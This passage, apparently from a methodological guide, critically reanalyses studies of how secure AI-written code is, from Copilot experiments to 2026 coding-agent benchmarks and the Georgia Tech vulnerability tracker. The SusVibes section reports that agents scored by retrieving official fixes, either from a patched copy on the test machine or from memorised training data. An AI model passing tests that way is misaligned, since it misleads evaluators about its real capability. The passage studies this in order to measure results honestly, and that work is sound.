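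The word "significantly" in their conclusion therefore depends on simpler comparisons of single tasks, and for one of those tasks the text and the results table give different counts. According to the text, 36 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the control group wrote database code open to SQL injection, which would be 12 of 33 people and 1 of 14. In the table, the control group's share is 21 percent, or 3 of 14, and only that count fits the text's figure of 64 percent correct answers in the control group. The published p-value of 0.041 is correct for 1 of 14, but with 3 of 14 it would be about 0.3.

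Broken code also affected the signing task. Graders could not assess 36 percent of the AI group's answers, mostly because they didn't run or were missing, compared with 14 percent of the control group's. This difference may explain some of the gap in secure answers on that task.

Sandoval and colleagues had students build a shopping list program with or without an AI assistant. Three of the researchers then read every submission without knowing which group it came from. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The AI group averaged fewer severe flaws per line. The researchers also used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine, to check whether the AI group's rate was at most 10 percent higher than the other group's. The result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold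 for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06).

The result changes direction when the unit is a function. Adding up the published results for the 11 functions gives these totals for code that compiled:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 169 | 226 | +34% |
| Severe flaws | 306 | 443 | +45% |
| Severe flaws per function | 1.81 | 1.96 | +8% |

The totals printed in the paper (290 flaws in 139 functions without AI and 451 in 204 with it) don't match the rows above them, but they lead to much the same conclusion. By those totals, the AI group had 6 percent more flaws per function and 56 percent more flaws overall. Most of the extra flaws came from extra code. The small rise in flaws per function is also partly due to the AI group completing more of the error-prone functions. With the control group's mix of functions, the AI group would have averaged 1.86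 flaws per function, only 3 percent more than the control group.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Perry and colleagues estimated a large effect, but their data were consistent with anything from a severe effect to none. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. A rate of security bugs up to 10 percent higher would have passed that test, so it could not establish that there were "no new security risks".

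The tasks probably matter most. In the four tasks where the AI group did worse, security depended on choosing a safe library or a safe way to handle input, and the assistant often chose badly. For the database task, it often joined strings instead of using a parameterised query. The shopping list task required people to manage memory by hand, and both groups commonly forgot to check whether a pointer was null before using it. Sandoval and colleagues traced 63 percent of the AI group's flaws to code that people had typed themselves, which made up 60 percent of the lines. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from AI in their C task.

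Both results come from 2022 models that completed text and couldn't run or test the code they wrote. Models now usually write the safe form of a database query, so at least one of the mistakes that Perry and colleagues observed should be much rarer.

### Whether Copilot repeats known human mistakes

Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with the programmers who had introduced 153 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. For each vulnerability, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then asked Copilot to continue the code. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in 51 cases (33.3 percent) and the project's later fix in 39 (25.5 percent). In the other 63 cases (41.2 percent) it wrote different code, which the researchers didn't check for new flaws.

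"Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?" concluded that Copilot was "not as bad as" human developers. But the study tested Copilot only in places where a person had made a mistake, so the human failure rate was necessarily 100 percent. A second programmer given the same 153 files would also have avoided some of the flaws.

A fair test would include places where people had written safe code, because Copilot could introduce flaws there. Suppose the 153 flawed places came from 15,300 in all, and Copilot wrote a flaw in 2 percent of the remaining 15,147 (both figures are invented). It would repeat 51 of the human flaws and add about 303 new ones, for a total of 354, more than twice the human count. At 0.2 percent, it would add about 30, for a total of 81, about half the human count. The experiment doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. It does show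 that Copilot didn't simply copy the mistakes of the code around it, although its training data may have included some of the projects, in flawed or fixed form.

### Experiments published in 2026

Jost and colleagues ran the largest experiment described here. They hired 159 developers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and had them build an application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working applications for five flaws. The table shows the percentage of applications with each flaw.

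| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40 | 17 | 20 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| Cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a request) | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Poor checking of input | 83 | 90 | 78 |
| Average number of flaws avoided, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

Gemini seems to have helped with flaws that have a standard solution, such as a well-known function for scrambling passwords, and to have done little for the others. No difference in overall score was statistically significant after correction for comparing three groups, though the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

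Jost and colleagues emphasise that programming experience significantly improved security and that Gemini couldn't fully replace it. The contrast is less sharp in their regression table, where about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23 percent and the paid version of Gemini raised them by 54 percent. The Gemini estimate was more uncertain and not statistically significant, but that isn't evidence that Gemini had no effect.

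The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to Gemini, because the researchers removed 30 of the 189 participants for using the wrong AI tool or for not using one when they were supposed to. The free Gemini group lost 14 members, the paid group 9 and the control group 7.

The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues avoids some of this because every developer worked both with and without Copilot, though on different tasks. In the easier task, opening an encrypted connection to a server, 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate. An experiment can't show whether a tool makes failure more or less likely when everyone fails, so the finding of no significant difference is weak evidence about Copilot's effect.

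The developers' prompts also mattered, because Copilot could fix some flaws it had left in the code when asked to improve security. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts. The researchers later reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an insecure protocol version and 42 percent of the missing name checks.

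Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant were more confident in their code's security than people without one. Mousavi and colleagues found that people were overconfident both with and without Copilot, with no significant difference between the two.

Of these four experiments with developers, only the one by Perry and colleagues points to a large loss of security. The two newer experiments are better evidence on chat assistants, but they didn't test the latest tools. Copilot was running GPT-4o, and neither experiment tested a coding agent that runs and checks its own work.

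### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

In an observational study, CodeRabbit compared 320 existing open-source pull requests that it classed as co-authored by AI with 150 that it presumed were human. It counted an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second, a ratio of 1.68. Many of these issues were unrelated to security. The largest gap was in readability, where problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common.

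The blog post doesn't give the size of the pull requests. If the AI-assisted ones were 68 percent longer on average, the two groups had the same number of issues per line. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found 0.74 times as many security alerts per line in AI code as in human code. At that rate, if AI-assisted pull requests were 2.1 times as long as human ones, they would have about 1.57 times as many alerts each, which is the ratio reported for CodeRabbit's security findings. The number of issues per pull request still matters to reviewers, but it doesn't measure how carefully the code was written.

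CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI co-authorship and assumed that pull requests without them were written by humans, which it acknowledges it can't guarantee. Undisclosed AI use would make the measured gap too small. For example, if a fifth of the 150 "human" pull requests had AI help and averaged the same 10.83 issues as the AI ones, the rest would average (6.45 − 0.2 × 10.83) / 0.8, or about 5.35, and the real ratio would be about 2 instead of the measured 1.7.

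Other differences between the groups could make the measured gap too large. Developers who leave AI signatures may work on newer projects with fewer reviewers, or may use AI for languages they don't know well. The blog post doesn't mention matching the groups by project, language or experience.

CodeRabbit identified issues with its own review tool, which may comment more often on the generic names and repeated patterns common in AI output.

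The post also gives ratios for particular weaknesses without the underlying counts. Suppose the 2.74 for cross-site scripting came from 41 findings in the AI group and 7 in the human group (invented numbers that give the right ratio). Its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 6.1, even if every finding were independent. Choosing the largest of several uncertain ratios for a headline makes an exaggerated figure more likely. The overall ratio of 1.68 is much less affected by this problem because it is based on thousands of issues, although the post notes that a few AI-assisted pull requests had unusually many.

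### Apiiro's tenfold increase

Apiiro studied code from inside large businesses. In a post on the company's blog, *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, Nussbaum (2025) reported that developers using AI made three to four times as many commits as colleagues who didn't. By June 2025, AI-generated code was introducing more than 10,000 new security findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024.

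Dividing ten by four to get 2.5 times as many flaws per line is not valid, because the fourfold figure compares people with and without AI, while the tenfold figure compares two months. The monthly total depends on how many developers use AI, how much code each writes with it, and how often that code is flawed.

Wider adoption alone could produce the whole increase. As an invented example, suppose 500 developers use an assistant in December, each makes 200 commits a month, and there is one security finding for every 100 commits. That gives 1,000 findings. If 5,000 developers use it in the same way in June, there are 10,000 findings at the same flaw rate. A real rise in the flaw rate may also have contributed, but the published figures can't show how much.

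The same post also describes the tenfold figure as a difference between AI-assisted teams and others, which would be a stronger claim. Only the comparison that gives dates has enough detail to interpret.

Nussbaum reported that developers using AI exposed access keys for Microsoft's Azure cloud service nearly twice as often as their colleagues. If that means twice as often per developer, and they made three to four times as many commits, they exposed keys about half to two-thirds as often per commit, though the company still had more leaked keys to replace.

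In the breakdown, flaws that let users gain extra privileges rose by 322 percent, to about 4.2 times their earlier level, and design flaws rose to about 2.5 times theirs. Syntax errors and logic bugs fell. If these changes cover the same period as the tenfold rise, some other category must have grown more than tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) names open-source dependencies and insecure coding as the main causes. A dependency finding usually means that a program uses an outside library with a known flaw, so an AI assistant may have chosen the library but didn't write the flaw.

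The two accounts also disagree about how many companies were studied. Nussbaum wrote of research inside "Fortune 50 enterprises", while SiliconANGLE described a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 code repositories, where staff used GitHub Copilot. SiliconANGLE's account is more specific and probably closer to the underlying data. Unless Apiiro says how many companies it studied, it is safer to treat the result as one company's experience. A company can change its scanner, security rules or projects within six months, and any of these changes could affect the number of findings.

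A before-and-after study can account for such changes by adding a comparison group. For example, researchers could follow open-source projects that adopted Cursor, using its configuration files to date the adoption, alongside similar projects that didn't. Suppose monthly findings rise from 100 to 160 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the others. The increase of 20 in the second group is an estimate of what would have happened without Cursor, so adoption accounts for about 40 of the 60 extra findings.

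Measuring how much code the projects added would show whether findings increased because there was more code or because there were more findings per line. If the adopting projects went from 100,000 to 150,000 new lines a month, their findings rose from 1 to 1.07 per thousand lines, and nearly all of the increase came from writing more code. This design controls for lasting differences between projects and for trends that affect all of them, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which lines AI wrote. It can't rule out that a team adopted Cursor because it was about to start a large and risky piece of work.

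### Half a million matched functions

In the largest comparisons, researchers start with human code and have models write their own versions. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, used 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public projects. They prompted three models with each function's docstring, a short description of what the function does, and ran the static analyser Semgrep on every version.

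The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding. The findings per thousand lines are estimates based on the average length of each author's functions.

| Author | Python functions flagged | Python findings per 1,000 lines | Java functions flagged | Java findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 7 | 3.0% | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 8.0% | 20 | 8.2% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 27 | 19.6% | 52 |
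| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 27 | 6.1% | 16 |

In Python, Qwen's code had almost the same number of findings per function as human-written code but nearly four times as many per line, because its functions were about a third as long. The function is the better unit here because both versions are supposed to do the same job, though nobody tested whether they did. DeepSeek returned nothing for more than 19,000 of the Python functions, and these empty answers could not contain flaws.

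The Python results also depend heavily on one type of weakness, failure to check for unusual conditions, which made up 13,157 of the 25,678 findings in human code. ChatGPT's code had 1.6 times as many findings as human code with this weakness included, and 3.1 times as many without it. Command injection, by contrast, was more common in ChatGPT's code, with 13,419 findings compared with 2,243 in human code, so a single ratio doesn't show how the kinds of flaw differ.

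This method controls for the described purpose of each function, the language and the detection method, which CodeRabbit's comparison largely doesn't, but it doesn't control for what the programmer or model knew. Egli and Balebako object that the models arguably had a different task because they received a description extracted from finished code. The original programmers could also see the rest of the project, and reviewers may have corrected their work before the researchers collected it. The method therefore compares published human code with a model's unreviewed first attempt. That probably favours the human code, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to who wrote the code.

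The same team's later study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, covers 787,562 sets of functions and adds C. In Python and Java, the models' code again had more findings than human code, and more severe ones, but in C it had fewer high-severity memory errors. One possible reason is that the models' functions were about half as long and may have handled less memory. The C result fits the two early experiments, in which AI did no clear harm in C, but *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found that AI code did worse in that language.

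The ChatGPT code in the 2025 study dates from April 2023, so its ratios are weak evidence about current models. The later study includes a trial of Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, about a third of which led to security findings. But the researchers picked those tasks because they tend to cause problems, so the result can't replace the older comparison between models and people.

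## Checking whether a result can be repeated and still holds

A result is reproducible if other people get the same numbers when they rerun the analysis on the original data, and it replicates if they get a similar answer when they repeat the study with new data. Even a result that passes both tests may not apply to the tools developers use now. For example, anyone who reanalysed the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for the New York University team in 2021 should still find about 40 percent of them vulnerable, but that figure can't be used to predict how often an agent released last month writes vulnerable code.

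### The Copilot study, repeated

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the original Copilot study with a newer version of Copilot. They kept 29 scenarios covering 12 types of weakness and left out the C programs and hardware designs. After removing duplicates and code that wouldn't compile, they checked the remaining suggestions with CodeQL or by hand. They found 112 of 411 suggestions vulnerable (27.3 percent), compared with 209 of 572 (36.5 percent) for the same scenarios in the original study.

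The size of the fall depends on how the suggestions are counted. These figures all come from the scenario-by-scenario results:

| Way of counting | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| Without four scenarios whose CodeQL checks changed | 37.9% | 31.3% |
| Every scenario weighted equally | 39.6% | 20.9% |
| Copilot's first suggestion only | 11 of 29 | 5 of 29 |

The four scenarios in the second row involve hard-coded passwords and unpacking an archive. The original team wrote its own CodeQL checks for these scenarios, but they no longer worked with the newer version of CodeQL. Majdinasab and colleagues replaced them, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the analysis.

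They also removed duplicates more strictly, treating two suggestions as the same if only the names or comments differed. If Copilot offered one safe answer 20 times with different variable names, that answer now counted once. This left one scenario with a single suggestion. The overall rates therefore describe the variety of Copilot's suggestions better than they describe what a developer would usually see.

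Looking only at the first suggestion is closer to a developer's experience, and by that measure nine scenarios improved and three got worse. If nothing had changed, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about one time in seven. The direction of change also varied by weakness, and for unsafe loading of stored data, the vulnerable share rose from 20 of 68 suggestions to 35 of 57.

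The repeat is reasonable evidence that Copilot had improved on these scenarios and still made many of the same mistakes, but weaker evidence about why the results improved. In February 2023, GitHub announced a filter for hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and unsafe file paths, but two of those three are the areas where the CodeQL checks had changed. Majdinasab and colleagues couldn't separate the causes by running the old Copilot through the new analysis, because they couldn't determine which version the original team had used. They published their own code samples and scripts, so other people can at least reproduce the 27 percent.

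### Why repeating a study is difficult

The missing version number is typical. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers rated each paper for nine pitfalls. Their initial agreement was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion.

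| Pitfall | Papers with it throughout | Papers with it partly or probably |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model can't be identified | 53 | 9 |
| Test data may be in the model's training data | 15 | 32 |
| Findings are extended to models nobody tested | 14 | 20 |
| The input is too long for the model, so part is cut off | 14 | 10 |
| One fixed or vague prompt serves every model | 13 | 10 |
| The model was trained on AI-written data | 10 | Not given |
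| AI labelled the data and nobody checked the labels | 8 | 7 |
| The model may rely on irrelevant clues | 4 | 18 |
| Training data from the internet may have been tampered with | 3 | 17 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and they discussed only 16 percent of the instances of these pitfalls. In 53 papers, the model could not be identified, and none of them mentioned this problem. Only four of the 72 papers were about generating secure code, so these frequencies describe the wider field.

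**Withdrawn and updated models.** A product name such as "GPT-4" can cover several versions, and companies may change or remove them without telling users. Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech detection experiment whose paper named the model as "GPT-4". The three versions they tested detected between 41 and 82 percent of hateful posts. In coding products, the model can also vary within a single test. When Endor Labs (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in the coding agent Cursor, Cursor served both "thinking" and "no-thinking" variants during the run.

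A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Copilot also returned a random number of suggestions to Majdinasab and colleagues, regardless of how many they requested. Testing a model once on each of several hundred tasks can give a fair estimate of its average performance, but it can't show whether the model solves any particular task reliably.

**Unstated settings.** Many people run open models in compressed form to save memory. Evertz and colleagues tried to trick CodeLlama into revealing a secret, using copies from two distributors that were both nominally compressed to 4 bits. The attacks succeeded in 15 percent of attempts on one copy and 58 percent on the other. A paper that reported only "CodeLlama, 4-bit" would not tell readers which copy it had tested.

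A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, since benchmarks often use public code. Evertz and colleagues trained small models to detect vulnerable code and mixed a fifth of the test cases into the training data. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. But when the researchers gave seven ready-made models the first halves of 100 functions from a public collection of vulnerabilities, none of the models completed any function correctly. So a test being public doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

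Comparing a model's scores on older and newer flaws is a partial check for memorisation. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in Java code, splits its test cases for each model by whether the CVE appeared before or after the model's training data ended. A much higher score on the older cases would suggest that the model had memorised them.

**Unpublished prompts and outputs.** Nobody can repeat a study exactly without its prompts or check its scoring without its outputs. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) had to leave a rival method out of their comparison because its code and data weren't available.

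### From single suggestions to coding agents

The Copilot studies measured how a model filled one gap in a file, but by 2026 developers were asking coding agents to build whole features. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark for this way of working.

Each candidate task started from a commit that fixed a known vulnerability in an open-source Python project. The feature containing the flaw was removed from the version before the fix, and an AI agent wrote a request for that feature. The coding agent under test then had to build it again. The project's existing tests checked whether the feature worked, and tests from the security fix checked whether the flaw had returned. A task qualified only if the old, flawed code passed the feature tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both.

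The current version has 186 tasks, and solutions average 175 lines, far longer than a typical Copilot suggestion. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open research tool, produced the most working solutions, solving 57.0 percent of tasks, but its solutions both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8 percent of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro in the same tool had the highest share that did both, 12.9 percent, although it produced far fewer working solutions.

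In one of its failures, Claude wrote a password-checking function for Django, a popular web framework. The function worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames existed. Ordinary tests wouldn't detect this, which helps explain why an agent that can run tests can still write insecure code.

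Every task is based on a place where a programmer once wrote a flaw, as in the study of Copilot and known human mistakes, so the scores can't show whether agents do worse than people.

Endor Labs, which runs SusVibes on commercial products for its leaderboard, also repeated four of the original combinations of model and agent on an earlier set of 200 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 55.3 percent for working code and 7.8 percent for code that was also secure. In all four cases, the score for code that both worked and was secure was within four percentage points of the one Zhao and colleagues reported, so the main result replicates reasonably well.

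It no longer describes the best agents. The newer results below come from Endor Labs and from Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, a post on the company's blog:

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
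| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% |

The joint score has more than quadrupled, though well over half of the working solutions from the two newest models still failed the security tests. Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one agent is better than another, because each agent attempted each task only once. The percentages are consistent with 179 scored tasks, which would put Fable 5.1 five tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra. If an agent had an even chance of success on 60 of those tasks and always got the same result on the others (a hypothetical split), its total would typically differ by five or six tasks between two runs.

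The score depends on the agent program as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had a joint score of 20.7 percent in Cursor and 14.5 percent in Claude Code.

### How memorised answers changed the ranking

Those two scores for Opus 4.8 were originally 24.7 and 23.5 percent. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) explains that Endor Labs lowered them after finding errors in its scoring and signs that agents had recovered the official fixes. Some agents had found a repaired copy of the program already installed on the test machine, but in 137 of the 182 confirmed cases across the leaderboard, the model seemed to be reproducing the fix from its training data. The evidence for this included long comments copied word for word and CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task.

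This is stronger evidence of memorisation than Evertz and colleagues found, though it concerns newer models and a different test. An AI model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, so some of the 137 may be mistakes. Models could also have memorised other fixes without copying anything distinctive.

In September 2026, Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, published scores with and without the memorised solutions. With them, Opus 5 led Fable 5.1 by 46.4 to 41.3 percent. When Endor Labs counted them as failures, Fable 5.1 led by 37.4 to 32.4 percent. (The 36.9 percent in the later post is one task lower.)

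A third option is to drop the affected tasks, since a memorised answer doesn't show what the model would have written if it hadn't memorised one. Endor Labs removed 33 working solutions for Opus 5 and 12 for Fable 5.1. Dropping those tasks from the total of 179 leaves Opus 5 with 58 secure solutions in 146 tasks and Fable 5.1 with 67 in 167, or about 40 percent each. The ranking therefore depends on the code one has in mind, because a remembered fix is as safe as any other for someone using the same public library but is less likely to help with a company's private code.

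### The newest tests

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages: filling in a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six agents produced working code on 74 to 91 percent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest joint score, 25.1 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.7 percent.

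The researchers deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes, and their main prompts didn't mention security. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score to 46.2 percent. Two of the other three models they retested gained 16 or 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. A reader who saw only the first scores could badly underestimate how well these agents can do when asked for secure code.

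Al Mamun and Uddin reported a very different figure in the same month. Their method, which looks up relevant weaknesses and writes its own tests, produced working and secure code in 92.1 percent of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used CWEval, whose tasks need only about ten lines of code. Neither 25 nor 92 percent is a general rate for AI in late 2026. An old figure from short tasks should be compared only with a new one from short tasks.

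The most recent test, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), covers five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers asked each model to write missing code in C and C++ projects. They prepared two copies of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere was safe and one in which it wasn't, and ran every task five times. On average, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower in the unsafe copies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent.

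The comparison covered only 20 pairs of tasks from five projects, and the security test used one known attack. On separate web applications that didn't depend on the surrounding code, the gap averaged 7.8 points. But Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in Copilot's database code in 2021, and that finding has held up much better than their 40 percent figure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, which none of these tests includes.

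### Deciding whether to use an old figure

1. Find the model, the product it ran in and the date of the test. If the source doesn't give them, don't use the figure for any particular tool.
2. Look for the same test on a newer version. If there is one, use the new figure for the present and the pair for the trend, after checking that the tasks and scoring stayed the same.
3. If there isn't, compare the way of working. A rate for single suggestions is a poor estimate for an agent that can read a whole project, and the error could go in either direction.
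4. Check whether the model could have seen the answers. If so, look for its score on vulnerabilities published after its training data ended.
5. Treat patterns separately from rates. A pattern that has appeared in several generations of tools, such as copying unsafe code nearby, is a reasonable guide to the next one until someone tests it.

The 40 percent figure from 2021 is a useful baseline for measuring Copilot's progress on the same scenarios, but not for estimating the risk of code written today. The 11.8 percent from SusVibes is still a fair result for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, but it was out of date within a year as a figure for AI coding agents in general.

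## Reading vulnerability databases and incident reports

Vulnerability databases and incident reports describe flaws in software that people released, which benchmarks can't do. But a flaw enters these records only after someone has looked for it, recognised it and published it. The record also seldom identifies who or what wrote the faulty line.

### How Georgia Tech traces a flaw to an AI tool

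In May 2025, a laboratory at Georgia Tech began to fill in that missing detail with a public tracker, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that everyone was calling AI code insecure but "nobody is actually tracking it". The team works in five steps:

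1. Collect advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the software it affects. Most come from bulk downloads of GitHub's advisory database and similar collections.
2. Find the commit that fixed the flaw, usually from a link in the advisory.
3. Trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, using `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line.
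4. Check that earlier commit for marks of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
5. Have an AI model study the fix and the earlier commit, and decide whether the AI-marked commit caused the flaw.

One case that passed all five steps is CVE-2026-32890, a critical cross-site scripting flaw in the program Anchorr. It let Discord users with no special privileges steal every secret the program held. The tracker lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the source of the faulty code.

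Tracing a flaw back to its origin is the least reliable step. The last commit to touch a line may be one in which an agent reformatted a mistake that a person made years earlier. And if the flaw is a missing permission check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no old line to trace. According to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), standard tracing tools don't reliably identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability, and AI agents do better but still make errors. The model in the fifth step should catch some of these errors, because it can examine more than the traced line.

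According to the Vibe Security Radar's method page, the verifier in the fifth step is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, but according to the tracker's front page, GPT-5.4 verified each recent case. The number of AI tools covered also differs. It is "15+" in the project's code repository, 40 on the method page and about 50 in Zhao's interview. These differences probably arose just because the project was changing quickly, but a change in method could move the monthly count without any change in the software it tracks.

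Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" in the code repository. That would be true only if every case on the list were correct. SSLab reports a precision of about 80 percent for an initial screening but gives no figure for the deeper investigation that follows. If the final list were also 80 percent correct, about 62 of the 78 cases would be real.

Matching names can also produce false positives. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the commits cited in GitHub's advisories for signs of AI tools and found 498 advisories with a match. They discarded 29 of them because the "Devin" credited as co-author was one of two people with that first name, not the coding agent.

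Security advisories usually cite the commits that fix a vulnerability. In that study, after the corrections, 448 advisories cited a commit that credited an AI tool. Anyone who counted these as "vulnerabilities linked to AI" would blame AI for flaws it had probably helped to fix.

### From 78 cases to a percentage

The Georgia Tech team confirmed 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March up to the 20th. *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 article from Georgia Tech, reports about 18 for 2025, which brings the total to 74. By 24 March the tracker listed 78 cases, 43 of them rated high or critical.

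Some of the growth reflects a rise in advisories of every kind. In Segal and colleagues' data, GitHub published about 300 reviewed advisories a month in 2025 and at least 1,366 in March 2026, which is at least four and a half times as many. Georgia Tech's cases rose from two or three a month to 35, roughly a thirteenfold increase. The comparison is rough because the Georgia Tech team also uses other databases, but the rise in advisories probably explains only part of the growth in cases. More use of AI agents and more signing of commits could explain the rest.

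The 24 March snapshot gives two possible denominators. The team had scanned 46,831 advisories, and 24 percent of them had a fix that it could trace:

- Share of all advisories: 78 / 46,831 = 0.17%
- Share of advisories with a fix: 78 / (0.24 × 46,831) = 78 / 11,239 = 0.7%

The second figure is better because it excludes advisories without a known fix, which could never have become cases. Neither figure measures the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused.

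Comparing these percentages with AI's share of new code makes AI-written code look much safer than code in general, a result that Zhao doesn't find credible and blames on "detection blind spots". In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimated that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4 percent of public commits on GitHub. Dividing 4 by 0.17 would make AI-written code about 24 times safer, and dividing by 0.7 would make it about six times safer.

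Work without a signature goes uncounted, but that can't explain the whole gap. The 4 percent presumably also counts only commits that Claude Code signed, so unsigned work is missing from both sides of the comparison.

A bigger problem is that many flaws disclosed in March 2026 had been in the software since before coding agents existed. The 4 percent figure covers commits made in early 2026, and nobody had yet found most of the flaws in those. Suppose that only a tenth of the 11,239 traceable flaws were in code written since agents became common (an invented share). The 78 cases would then be 7 percent of the flaws that an agent could have caused, and AI-written code would no longer look safer.

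The two figures also cover different software. Advisories mostly concern published packages that other people use, while public commits also include homework, personal websites and abandoned experiments, which almost never receive an advisory. The projects behind these packages often combine several commits into one before merging, which can delete the line crediting an AI co-author. A commit can be one corrected word or 5,000 new lines, so even a correct share of commits doesn't measure the share of code.

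### Why Claude Code leads the list

Claude Code wrote the faulty code in 27 of March's 35 cases, according to The Register. GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and Aether one each. This ranking mostly reflects which tools sign their work. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's suggestions in the editor leave no trace. ("Always" is too strong, since users can change or remove the signature.)

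In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) counted signed commits in 1,226 established open-source projects between June 2025 and August 2026. Five agents signed about 170,000 commits, of which Claude Code made 83 percent and Copilot 16 percent. Claude Code accounted for 77 percent of March's flaws and Copilot for 11 percent. The projects and dates don't match exactly, but Claude Code has about as many flaws as its number of signed commits would predict. Among the advisories for which Segal and colleagues found a repair commit crediting AI, 68 percent credited Claude Code, more than any other tool. The list is therefore no evidence that Claude Code writes less secure code than its competitors.

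OpenAI's Codex has no cases in the March breakdown, although many developers use it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI tools. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 843 signed commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. But in a separate collection of pull requests, Codex had more than any other agent. A tracker that checks commits will nearly always miss Codex.

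The search method affects the count even for a single tool. Looking only for Anthropic's bot address in the author field would have found 28,154 of those Claude Code commits, or 3.3 percent. Khosravani and Mockus found the rest from text in the commit messages. The Georgia Tech team checks both places, so its undercount for Claude Code should be much smaller than thirtyfold.

Defaults can change too. Horikawa and colleagues note that the default setting for naming Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed in three consecutive releases. Such a change could make the number of vulnerabilities attributed to Copilot rise or fall suddenly, even if developers used the tool exactly as before.

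### The estimate of five to ten times more

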